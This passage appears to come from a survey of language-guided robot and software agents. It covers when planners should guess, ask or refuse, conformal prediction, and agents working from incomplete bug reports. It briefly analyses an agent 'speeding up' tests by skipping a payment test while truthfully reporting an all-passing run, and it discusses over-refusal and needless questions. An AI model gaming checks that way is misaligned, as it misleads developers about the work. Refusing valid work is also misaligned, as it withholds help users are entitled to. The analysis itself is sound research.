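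A vision-language model placed these boundaries wherever the player's objective or target changed. Fixed-length segments could instead split one long objective or merge several short ones. Two other models checked the labels, and human reviewers then approved 95.8% of those models' assessments of 500 trajectories, all of which had already passed the automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues did not train an agent on the data, so it is still unknown whether the boundaries improve switching.

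Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, trained controllers for seven games without human demonstrations. Each controller learned by playing for reward, while GPT-4o looked at segments of up to 20 steps and wrote an instruction that would have produced each one. The controller then learned to repeat its own actions when given that instruction and to signal when an instruction was complete. The planner is an ordinary vision-language model with no extra training, so users can replace it.

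The table shows scores with GPT-4o as the planner. Each game has its own scale.

| Game | Planner and controller | GPT-4o chooses every action | Controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 891 | 670 | 809 |
| Crafter | 14.1 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Minecraft (obtaining a diamond) | 11.7 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Overcooked | 193.2 | 180.4 | 170.2 |
| Pico Park | 70.1 | 50.3 | 30.7 |

The combination did best in every game, including the two not shown. The controller alone beat GPT-4o in Atari and Crafter, where fast reactions or practice may matter more. GPT-4o did better in Overcooked and Pico Park, which require players to coordinate.

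The wording of the training labels also mattered. With another planner, Qwen, the Minecraft score was 11.1 when a model wrote the labels, 9.9 when they came from templates, and 8.3 when they were random strings. A controller trained without instructions scored 8.2, about the same as with random strings, so the gain came from the labels' meaning rather than from extra text alone. Small differences between these scores are less reliable, because similar combinations of Qwen and a controller trained on GPT labels scored from 9.6 to 11.1 across the paper's experiments.

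### Requests that only imply a task

"I am thirsty" describes the speaker, so the robot has to infer that an action would help. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE, a system designed for such requests. Its two levels communicate through a chosen object instead of a sentence.

The slow level uses GPT-5 to name a suitable object and its main attributes. A detection program finds candidates in the camera image, GPT-5 picks one, and another program marks where to hold it and which part to use for the task. The fast level then tracks the object as the robot moves. It compares the scene with stored examples of similar requests and makes about ten decisions per second. If it can no longer find a suitable object, it calls the slow level again.

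AIDE finds similar requests by comparing what the needed object must be able to do. GPT-5 rates each request and each object on 19 properties, and requests with similar ratings share examples. For "I want to crack walnuts", a heavy book could therefore replace a missing hammer. If no suitable object is visible, the robot searches a likely place, such as the fridge for a cold drink.

In two sets of 200 test cases, AIDE chose a correct object in about 95% of cases, while SayCan did so in 42.5% and 59%. AIDE produced a fully correct plan in 83% and 88% of cases, while GPT-5 alone produced correct plans in 29.5% and 33.5%. When the object was not visible, AIDE succeeded in 64% and 65% of cases, and no other method exceeded 12%.

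But the test favours AIDE, because the requests and images came from a collection that the researchers had built with AIDE's own slow level and screened for valid results. A comparison on independently collected requests would be fairer.

Removing the fast level lowered the share of correct plans only slightly, to 80.5% and 87%, but each decision then took about half a minute. Removing the slow level lowered it to 74% and 79%. The fast level therefore mainly makes the system quick enough to use, while the slow level helps with unfamiliar cases.

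### Choosing one reading without announcing it

When the planner turns a vague request into a definite command, it can hide that there was a choice. Suppose a user asks SayCan for a drink, and "find a cola" scores 0.31 while "find a water" scores 0.30. The controller receives "find a cola", just as it would if the scores were 0.90 and 0.01. A planner could use how close the scores are to decide whether to ask the user, but SayCan only takes the highest one.

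The robot's abilities also influence how it interprets a request. For the spilled drink, SayCan brought the user a sponge. The user may have wanted the robot to wipe the table, but wiping is not among the skills Ahn and colleagues list. AIDE's real robot responded to "I am thirsty" by picking up a cup, which helps only if the cup contains a drink or the user can fill it.

Success rates may not reveal such misreadings. SayCan's judges accepted any plan they thought could fulfil the request. This standard works for a coarse request but not for an underspecified one, because the judges cannot know which results the speaker would have rejected.

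Hi Robot's planner can speak, and its training data included confirmations and clarifications, so it could announce that it is fetching the KitKat and give the user a chance to object. But the published scores measure its commands and the objects it moved, not how often it announces a doubtful choice.

### Commands that the controller cannot follow

A planner that writes free-form commands can issue ones the controller cannot carry out. In the Hi Robot tests, GPT-4o was given a list of common skill labels and told to choose among them, but still produced "pick up bermuda triangle". It also told the robot to pick up an object while its gripper was full. A list of permitted commands would not prevent this second error, because the command uses familiar words. SayCan's estimates of whether a skill will succeed could prevent it, if they were accurate.

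Commands can also be too vague. Tang and colleagues checked 200 new instructions for each combination of three planners and three games, and found that the controllers followed 86% to 97% of them. The most common failures came from instructions such as "explore a bit more" or "try something different". Here the planner had passed the vagueness on to a controller that was less able to resolve it.

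One remedy is to test commands on the controller before using them. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Adaptation via Language Optimization*, did this for new tasks with five human demonstrations each. GPT-4o proposed several ways of dividing the task into steps. For each proposal, the method gave the steps to an existing controller and measured how far its predicted actions were from the demonstrated ones:

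cost = Σₜ ‖ aₜ − π(sₜ, cₜ) ‖²

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, and cₜ is the step that applies at that time. The method also tries different times for switching between steps and keeps the proposal with the lowest total cost. A step that the controller doesn't interpret correctly tends to produce the wrong actions, so the method rejects its proposal.

This selects the best wording without retraining the controller, but cannot add a missing skill. Myers and colleagues assume the controller has already learned movements like those in the new task. They also use the same sequence of steps wherever the objects start, so the plan has no extra step if, for example, the drawer is unexpectedly closed.

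### Steps that fail unnoticed

Even a correct plan can fail if the planner doesn't notice that a step went wrong. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and the robot never retries, it completes the whole plan only about 60% of the time. When Ahn and colleagues added drawers to SayCan's kitchen, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them.

After running a skill, SayCan adds the skill's description to the language model's prompt, whether or not the skill worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the next success estimates can reflect the new camera image, but the language model still scores the next skills as if the robot had picked up the sponge. The language model can also stop too early, which caused most of the failures on SayCan's longest requests, for example when the robot brought one object but not the second.

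Hi Robot reduces the problem by choosing a new command from fresh images every second, so it can repeat a command after a missed grasp. However, its planner gets no direct feedback on how well the controller did, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation.

Tang and colleagues' controller sends a completion signal, but that signal may not reveal failures. In training, the researchers marked the end of every labelled segment as complete, and the label described what the controller had actually done. A failed attempt to mine stone would probably get a different label, so the controller had few examples of trying and failing to carry out an instruction.

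Commands can also arrive too late. In Minecraft, the next instruction arrived on average 51 steps after the completion signal, and the controller kept following the old one until then. Waiting for the planner would prevent this, but doing so cut the speed from 37.5 to 13.4 steps per second.

AIDE checks for failure by looking for a suitable object in the scene. This check detected 63.5% and 57.1% of failures in the two test sets. With a person's help, the slow level recovered about 41% and 42% of failures. A plausible but unwanted object can pass the check, so the robot may not detect that it has misread the request.

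When several agents work together, the team can fail even if every controller follows its instruction. Tang and colleagues examined 100 failures in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. In 96 of them, the planners had given both players nearly the same subtask. Only three involved a controller that did not follow its instruction.

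## When to guess, ask or refuse

A planner that turns a vague request into a definite command makes a choice for the speaker. The robot could ask instead, but if it asks about everything, it saves people little effort. Whether it should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble the question would cause.

### The ask-or-guess rule

Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is the right one, L the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and k the cost of a question, including the delay and the user's annoyance. A robot that guesses has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and one that asks and gets a correct answer pays k. Asking therefore pays when

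(1 − p)L > k

which is the same as p < 1 − k/L.

Suppose a fridge holds two containers of soup, and the robot is 90% sure that the user means the blue one. Suppose also that asking a question counts as a loss of 1 unit. If the request is "bring me the soup", a mistake means one more trip to the fridge, a loss of, say, 4 units. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the robot should guess. If the request is "throw the soup away", a mistake destroys tonight's dinner, a loss of, say, 40 units. The expected loss from guessing is now 4, so the robot should ask. It needs to be 75% sure to fetch the soup without asking, but 97.5% sure to throw it away.

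The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the robot is right in about 90% of the cases in which it reports 90%. Suppose it reports 98% for the blue container but is right in only 80% of such cases. It calculates an expected loss of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking, so it throws the soup away without asking. The true expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8.

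The rule also assumes that the robot will act correctly once it hears the answer. If it does so with probability q, asking is worthwhile only when (q − p)L > k. *OntoPlan* (2026), a robot planning system that asks questions before it plans, reached the goal in eight of ten ambiguous tasks when users answered its questions, but in only one when it received a fixed automatic reply instead.

A robot can raise q by choosing its questions well. The usual criterion is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the target. Suppose four mugs differ in height by a few millimetres, and two of them are red. Asking for the height could identify the mug at once, a gain of 2 bits, while asking for the colour gains only 1 bit. But few people know the height of their mug, so the colour question is probably better. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano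 and Tamukoh, 2026) combines information gain with how easily people can answer. The system found the right object 88.5% of the time on a set of 120 scenes.

### Conformal prediction

One way to deal with unreliable probabilities is to correct for them using past cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) does this with KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model.

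The model first proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question over these options, and its probabilities for the five letters serve as scores. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against long descriptions, because a sentence's probability tends to fall as it gets longer.

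KnowNo checks these scores against N calibration scenarios in which people have marked the right option. If the model gave the right option in scenario i a score of fᵢ, the nonconformity score is

κᵢ = 1 − fᵢ

A nonconformity score is large when the model gave the right option low confidence. The user chooses an acceptable error rate ε. The method sorts the N nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as its cut-off q̂. In a new scene, the method keeps every option with a confidence score of at least 1 − q̂. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks for help.

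An invented example has nine calibration scenarios and an error rate of 20%. The model gave the right options scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the cut-off is the eighth-smallest nonconformity score, which is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The method therefore keeps options with a score of at least 0.30.

| Scores in the new scene | Surviving options | What the robot does |
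|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | the first | acts |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | the first two | asks which of the two |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.20, 0.16, 0.10 | none | asks for help |

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other nine, the nonconformity score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score is at or below the cut-off in eight of those places, so the right option is kept at least 80% of the time.

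This holds however bad the model's scores are, but worse scores leave more wrong options in place, so the robot asks more often. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased towards the letters D and E. KnowNo still reached its target of 85% correct plans with GPT-3.5 in a kitchen task, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L.

The basic guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets, so it may not hold for a particular set of nine. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter cut-off, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling the examples took about four hours for tasks with several steps. For these tasks, the method treats each sequence of steps as one example and uses the lowest score the model gave to any correct step in it.

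In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, but its language model had information about only some of them. Over 50 trials, the robot produced correct plans 76% of the time, against a target of 75%, while a robot that never asked questions managed 41%. The first robot asked a question at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. By the ask-or-guess rule, asking was worthwhile if the burden of the questions in a trial with questions was less than about 38% of the loss from a wrong plan (the 0.35 gain in accuracy divided by 0.92).

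### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios resemble the calibration set, that users answer truthfully, that the language model has a correct description of the objects and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The last assumption failed in the kitchen, where 87% of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

It also applies only on average across scenarios. If 90% of requests are clear and 10% are ambiguous, a robot can misread every ambiguous request and still meet an 85% target. It also counts all mistakes equally, whether the robot fetches the wrong soup or throws the wrong soup away. The ask-or-guess rule would require a much lower error rate for throwing things away. A designer could calibrate separately for actions where mistakes are more serious, but would need enough examples of each kind of action.

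Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any step. Their system draws several possible movements from the robot's policy and predicts the outcome of each with a world model, a network trained to forecast what the camera will show. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and picks the one that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". Conformal prediction then determines which options survive:

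- If one movement survives, the robot carries it out.
- If several options survive, it asks the user what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" survives, it asks a person to demonstrate the movement and learns from the correction.

The difference between an unclear instruction and a task the robot can't do matters because answering a question takes the user a few seconds, whereas taking over the controls takes far more work. If the robot can't insert a block into a hole, asking which hole the user prefers doesn't help. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over earlier methods that choose among sampled movements without calibration.

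### Inferring the goal from words and actions

The second way to get usable probabilities is to model how the speaker's goal produces what they say and do. Someone walking towards a door with a full tray who says "can you hold that?" has made the request fairly clear. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant, CLIPS, that combines both kinds of evidence using Bayes' rule. In simplified form, the probability of a goal g is

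P(g | words, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(words | g) × P(actions | g)

CLIPS assumes that the speaker has a plan for both parties and takes roughly efficient steps towards the goal. The probability of a step falls exponentially with the expected effort of reaching the goal through it. To interpret the instruction, the program selects a few notable actions from the plan, and a language model estimates how likely a person would be to use those words to request them.

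The following numbers are invented. A player in a puzzle wants one of three gems, asks for a red key and walks left. All three gems are equally likely to be the goal at first.

| Gem | P(words given gem) | P(actions given gem) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 79% |
| Blue | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 13% |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 8% |

Yellow would have a probability of 47% based on the words alone, the same as blue, and 50% based on the actions alone, with green close behind. Combining the words and actions leaves little doubt that the answer is yellow.

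CLIPS excludes its own actions from the evidence. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still might conclude that the person had planned this and needed no help.

CLIPS estimates the goal, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. In one puzzle, the player asks for a red door to be opened. Only one of the two red doors leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so CLIPS opens that one. This works even though CLIPS has not determined which gem the player wants. The simple rule overstates the case for asking in such situations, because (1 − p)L assumes that every wrong guess about the goal leads to a harmful action.

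The table shows the average probability CLIPS gave to the true goal in tests on 30 puzzles with doors and keys and 25 simulated household problems, such as laying a table.

| Evidence | Puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human volunteers scored 0.67 on the puzzles, and CLIPS's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.93. A score of 1 was impossible because some puzzles did not contain enough information to identify the goal.

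These probabilities are only as good as the model of the speaker. If a person wanders about or changes plans, CLIPS may treat accidental steps as evidence of a goal. The players in the tests were scripted or simulated and mostly behaved as the model assumes. CLIPS also evaluates every possible goal, which is feasible with four gems but not with everything a person might want in a kitchen. It can't ask questions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that to future work. However, its estimates would be well suited to the ask-or-guess rule. In the invented example, the remaining 21% of doubt would justify a question if a mistake were more than about five times as bad as asking.

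### Asking about every detail

A request such as "tidy the desk" may have too many acceptable arrangements to list as options. Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) describe a system for such requests called CLARA, which is unrelated to the 2023 command-sorting system of the same name. A chatbot asks the user where things should go, for example whether books belong on the shelf or in a stack on the table. When it determines that it has enough information, it writes a list of instructions that image-editing programs use to produce a picture of the finished scene. The user can approve the picture or ask for changes.

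The picture addresses a weakness of the planners described earlier, which can choose one interpretation of an instruction without the user knowing. Rejecting a picture is much less trouble for the user than finding the desk wrongly rearranged.

Six people tried *CLARA* on three scenes and rated how well the final image matched their intention on a scale from 1 to 5. CLARA averaged 2.90, while Google's Gemini 2.0, which made an image without asking any questions, averaged 1.40. When Gemini received the instructions from CLARA's dialogue, it averaged 2.97, so the improvement came from the questions, not from CLARA's image editing. All three averages were below 3, the midpoint of the scale. The work dates from early 2025 and didn't involve a robot moving objects. The test also included only vague requests, so it can't show whether CLARA would ask unnecessary questions when a request was already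 clear.

### Driving commands that would cause a crash

Asking a question helps when the user wants something the agent can do. But some commands have no acceptable reading, such as "turn left" when there is a wall on the left. Codevilla and colleagues' branched network could not reject such a command, because the command alone determined which branch ran.

Wang, Ścibior and Wood (2019), in *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation*, separated the command that the car receives from the command that it executes. They trained a policy to work out the second from the first and the camera image. The recordings contained only sensible commands, so the researchers added altered copies in two ways:

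- For driving on open road, they changed the received command to left, right or straight but kept "stay in lane" as the executed command.
- For driving at a junction, they changed the received command to "stay in lane" but kept the turn that the driver had made.

The first change trains the policy to ignore a turn command where there is no junction. The second trains it to choose a real exit when nobody has given a direction.

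The researchers tested the policy on Codevilla and colleagues' driving tasks, with 10% of the commands changed at random. It succeeded in 83% of attempts in the training town and 65% in the new one. Four policies trained without the altered examples, including two versions of the branched network, succeeded in 7% to 19%. The researchers' earlier version, also trained without them, succeeded in 88% and 71% when all the commands were correct, so the protection apparently reduced success only slightly.

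The policy can detect only commands that conflict with the scene. If the planner sends "left" instead of "right" where both roads exist, nothing in the scene reveals the error. The added examples also omit a common case, a command to turn left at a junction where the only exits are right and straight ahead.

In *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving*, Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021) tested this case at ten places for each of three types of junction, each type lacking one exit. They gave the car either the direction of the missing exit or the instruction "follow lane". They counted a trial as unsafe if the car hit something, left the road or stopped in the middle of the junction.

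| Agent | Success with correct commands, training conditions | Success, new town and weather | Unsafe trials with wrong commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | 100% | 100% | 23 of 60 |
| MaRLn | 100% | 98% | 13 of 60 |
| Given a perfect outline of the scene | 100% | 100% | 35 of 60 |
| Camera images | 82% | 40% | 16 of 60 |
| Camera images, also trained to outline the scene | 90% | 68% | 3 of 60 |

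Learning by Cheating, the agent with perfect scores on ordinary driving, was the least safe when the command was wrong. The hardest places were junctions with no road straight ahead, where it usually drove on towards the obstacle. Another agent, which was also trained to label the parts of each image, turned left or right instead.

Carton and colleagues suggest that the agent relied more on its surroundings. They may be right, but it was not simply ignoring every command, since it succeeded 90% of the time with correct commands in the same town.

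### Teaching a robot to say no

*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMA, a benchmark for robot arms with 14,412 defective instructions, 159 of them kept for testing. The defects include wrong colours, wrong sizes or shapes, missing objects, impossible movements, dangerous requests and nonsense. Many are altered versions of real instructions. For example, "go push the blue block" became a request to push an orange block that wasn't there.

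One system uses a vision-language model to read the instruction and a separate policy to move the robot arm. The model's vocabulary has two extra tokens, one for passing a task description to the policy and one for rejecting the instruction and stopping the arm.

Each test began with a defective instruction, followed by five ordinary tasks with unfamiliar wording. RationalVLA completed all five tasks in 20.7% of tests. The best alternative, which used GPT-4o to screen instructions for the same kind of policy, completed all five in 6.2%.

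We can infer little about refusing from this result, because the score covers only the ordinary tasks. Song and colleagues also ran the same tasks without the defective instruction, which lets us separate the two effects. The table gives the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five.

| System | Without a defective instruction | With one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement policy alone | 1.42 | 0.88 | −0.54 |
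| GPT-4o screening the policy's instructions | 1.42 | 1.30 | −0.12 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 | −0.22 |

When the policy worked alone, the defective instruction considerably reduced its success on later tasks, probably because the policy moved objects that those tasks needed. Both systems that could reject instructions avoided much of this loss, and the GPT-4o version avoided slightly more of it than RationalVLA. Almost all of RationalVLA's lead over the GPT-4o version came from understanding unfamiliar wording. On a real arm, RationalVLA completed 80.0% of tasks that followed a defective instruction, compared with 8.3% for the GPT-4o version, but the rates were already 85.0% and 16.7% without a defective instruction.

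Prompting can also make planners built on general models more cautious. Yeke and colleagues gave several of these planners 6,069 instructions that called for a question or a refusal. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked or refused on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did so on only 16.5%. Prompting raised the robot model's rate to 93.6%. However, a planner that refused everything would score 100% on this set. The set also counts "move the wooden block" as calling for a question whenever there are several distinguishable blocks, although a speaker may not care which one moves.

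### Robots that start without being asked

Refusing an instruction is harder for a policy that has never learned to stand still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that every recording used for behaviour cloning shows somebody doing a task, and that some developers also delete motionless moments. Such data contain no example in which the right action is to wait.

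Jang and colleagues tested six trained policies on LIBERO-Goal, where one scene allows ten tasks. With an empty instruction, every policy moved the arm in all 200 attempts. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of attempts, and each tended to complete the same one or two. Grant and colleagues reported low success rates for empty instructions, but they counted only the expected task. By that measure, π0.5 succeeded in 9.0% of attempts, although it completed some task in 94.0%.

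Feasible instructions determined which task the robot chose. When two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T received the instruction for another task in the scene, they completed it in 92% and 96% of attempts. But when told to do something impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", they never held still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of attempts.

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. The second was a gate that compares the policy's first planned movement with the one it would make for an empty instruction, and keeps the arm still if the two differ by no more than the policy's usual random variation. The third was fine-tuning on data in which 15% of the examples paired an empty, neutral or random instruction with no movement. In the table, "held still" means the arm touched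 nothing and moved less than 5 cm.

| Remedy | Held still when given no real task | Change in success on valid instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentence, six policies | 0% | 0 to −74.5 points |
| Gate, five policies | 96–100% | +1 to −8 points |
| Gate, π0.5 | 66–100% | −22.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, GR00T, three training runs | 1–100% | +2.5 to −1 points |

The added sentence never kept a robot still, just as "do not" had no apparent effect on π0.5 in the earlier experiments. For one policy, SmolVLA, it also reduced success on valid instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.

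The gate made π0.5 fail to start on 22% of valid instructions. One of the tasks it often blocked was the one π0.5 tends to do without an instruction. This weakness is built into the method, because asking for that task barely changes the planned movement, so the gate treats the instruction as empty.

Fine-tuning did not make the robot less likely to start valid tasks, and it stopped all unrequested tasks when the instruction was empty, neutral or meaningless. But the arm often drifted, by amounts that varied greatly between training runs. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, all three fine-tuned policies started moving every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of attempts. They had learned to recognise sentences that don't look like instructions, but not to check whether an instruction fits the scene.

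### Needless caution and wrong actions

Any safeguard makes two kinds of error: it lets some bad commands through and blocks some good ones. Suppose a share d of commands are invalid. A safeguard misses a fraction m of these and wrongly blocks a fraction f of the valid ones. If L is the average loss from acting on an invalid command and k the cost of blocking a valid one, the safeguard pays when

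d(1 − m)L > (1 − d) f k

Whether Jang and colleagues' gate is worth using depends heavily on its error rates. Suppose one command in a hundred is meaningless, perhaps because the microphone picked up a stray word. On the GR00T version that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, the gate missed 1.5% of nonsense inputs and blocked 1.5% of valid instructions. It would be worth using if acting on nonsense did more than about 1.5 times as much harm as blocking a valid command. On π0.5, it missed 34% and blocked 22%, so acting on nonsense would have to do about 33 times as much harm. It might do that much harm with a robot that handles knives, but probably not with one that moves bowls.

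Tests of caution should therefore mix good and bad commands. The scoring rule in *SG-CoT* (2026), another robot planning system, gives credit for a question only when the instruction is ambiguous. When the instruction is clear, the robot gets credit only for carrying out the correct actions, so always asking doesn't help. The rule weighs a needless question and a missed ambiguity equally, which suits a robot that stacks blocks better than one that throws food away.

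The risk of holding back also depends on the machine. A robot arm can usually wait, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction may cause a collision, which is why Carton and colleagues counted such stops as unsafe. A moving car may also have little time to ask a question. If it asks for directions 20 m before a fork while travelling at 10 m/s, its passenger has two seconds to answer, so it needs a safe choice ready in case no answer comes.

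## Software agents given incomplete task descriptions

A software agent can usually stop and ask more safely than a moving car, because a half-finished program does little harm while the agent waits. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that connects the model to a computer. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a click. The harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. If the request lacks a detail, the model still proposes something, much as π0.5 still moved its arm when its instruction was empty.

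### Where the missing details come from

Many details missing from a task description are in the project's files. An agent told to fix a date bug can search for the code that reads dates, run it and see what goes wrong. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents shortened bug reports and found that Claude Sonnet 4 compensated for the missing details by exploring the code at length and trying several fixes.

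Other details come from conventions that the model learned in pretraining. One of the shortened reports concerned a rule for deciding which century a two-digit year belongs to. Qwen 3 Coder drew on internet standards and the practice of other software, assumed that the program's fixed cut-off of 70 was the fault, and wrote a fix that turned out to be correct. Such guesses work only when the user wants the conventional behaviour.

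Later training shapes a model's habits, including how readily it asks questions. In the same study, the models almost never asked a question unless the prompt encouraged them to. Qwen 3 Coder was particularly rigid and searched the code again for the file to change even after the user had told it which one, as if following a fixed procedure for this type of task. This habit probably comes from training on similar tasks, but the study did not test that.

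### "Speed up the tests"

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "speed up the tests". A test run on the project's build server takes ten minutes. Installing packages takes five, one test that contacts a real payment service takes four, and 400 small tests take one minute in total. Shortening any of these three parts would fit the wording of the request.

| Change | Time saved | Evidence that would help to decide |
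|---|---|---|
| Keep the installed packages between runs | up to 5 minutes | Whether the developer is waiting for the server or for a laptop that already has the packages |
| Replace the payment service with an imitation | nearly 4 minutes | Whether other tests use imitations, or a note requires the real service |
| Skip the payment test | 4 minutes | Whether the project already keeps some tests for releases only |
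| Run the tests in parallel | up to 1 minute | Whether the tests write to the same database |
| Make the program itself faster | unknown | Whether the tests spend their time computing or waiting |

The timing log shows that running the tests in parallel would help little, since the payment test alone would still take four minutes. Unless the files contain a note about the payment service, nothing on the computer shows whether the developer would give up the payment test to save four minutes. An agent that skips the test can truthfully report a six-minute run in which every test passed.

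Under the ask-or-guess rule, the agent could keep the packages without asking, because the developer can easily reverse that change. It should ask before it weakens the payment test. "May I replace the real payment service?" is a good question because the developer can answer it in one word and the agent can't find the answer in the files.

### Shortened bug reports

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much such questions help. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, each with tests that the agent can't see. GPT-4o shortened each report until it described the general problem without the details needed to solve it. The agents worked under three conditions:

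- with the full report
- with the shortened report and nobody to ask
- with the shortened report and a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full one

The simulated user answered only from the report and its attached notes, and if the answer wasn't there, it replied that it didn't have the information. The researchers required the models to ask questions in the third condition because most would otherwise have skipped them.

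Every model solved the fewest issues with the shortened report alone, more when it could ask questions, and the most with the full report. Asking questions raised success by up to 74% relative to the shortened report alone. When they could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its own success rate with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues this way, which implies that it solved about half with full reports.

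A separate experiment tested whether models notice missing information. Each agent received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, while the strong prompt described them as critical to success.

| Model | Gaps missed, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Gaps missed, strong | Needless questions, strong |
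|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Under the strong prompt, Sonnet 4 was the best at telling complete reports from incomplete ones, with 89% of its decisions correct. Haiku also improved and asked few needless questions, but it still missed about two-thirds of the gaps. Llama asked questions about almost every report, complete or not. Qwen never asked any, although it was among the stronger programmers. The study counted questions only in the first three turns, so an agent that found a gap later got no credit for asking about it.

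Agents that asked more questions didn't necessarily ask better ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured the information an agent gained from the user's answers by how much they changed a numerical representation of what it had been told. Qwen gained slightly more than Sonnet 4 (0.179 versus 0.171) but asked about six questions per issue instead of four. The Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only for what it didn't contain. DeepSeek asked about implementation details that the user often didn't know, and Llama asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. The information measure doesn't separate useful details from irrelevant ones. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku gained almost the same amount, yet Haiku solved only 26.8% of the issues.

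The shortened reports were also vaguer than most incomplete reports that people write, which tend to keep error messages and fragments of code. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much ordinary gaps hurt performance. It may also overstate how much asking questions helps, because the simulated user always answers patiently.

*Ask or Assume*, a later study on an underspecified version of the same benchmark, used one part of the system to detect missing information in the task descriptions and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4% of the tasks, significantly more than a single agent did.

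### Gaps that appear during the work

A short bug report looks incomplete from the start, but in longer tasks the agent may have to begin work before it can see that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks built around such gaps, half in programming and half in writing database queries. Each task contains three to five pieces of information that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, but nothing in the database defines "quick". The agent has a tool for asking a simulated person, who answers only questions that target one of the gaps.

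The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts and the share of gaps its questions resolved.

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, may ask | Gaps resolved | Programming, full information | Programming, may ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
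| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The scoring partly explains these drops, because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps resolves all four only 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also removed any gap that agents could fill by guessing or searching. Everyday requests contain many gaps that a sensible guess would fill, so the results describe the hardest cases.

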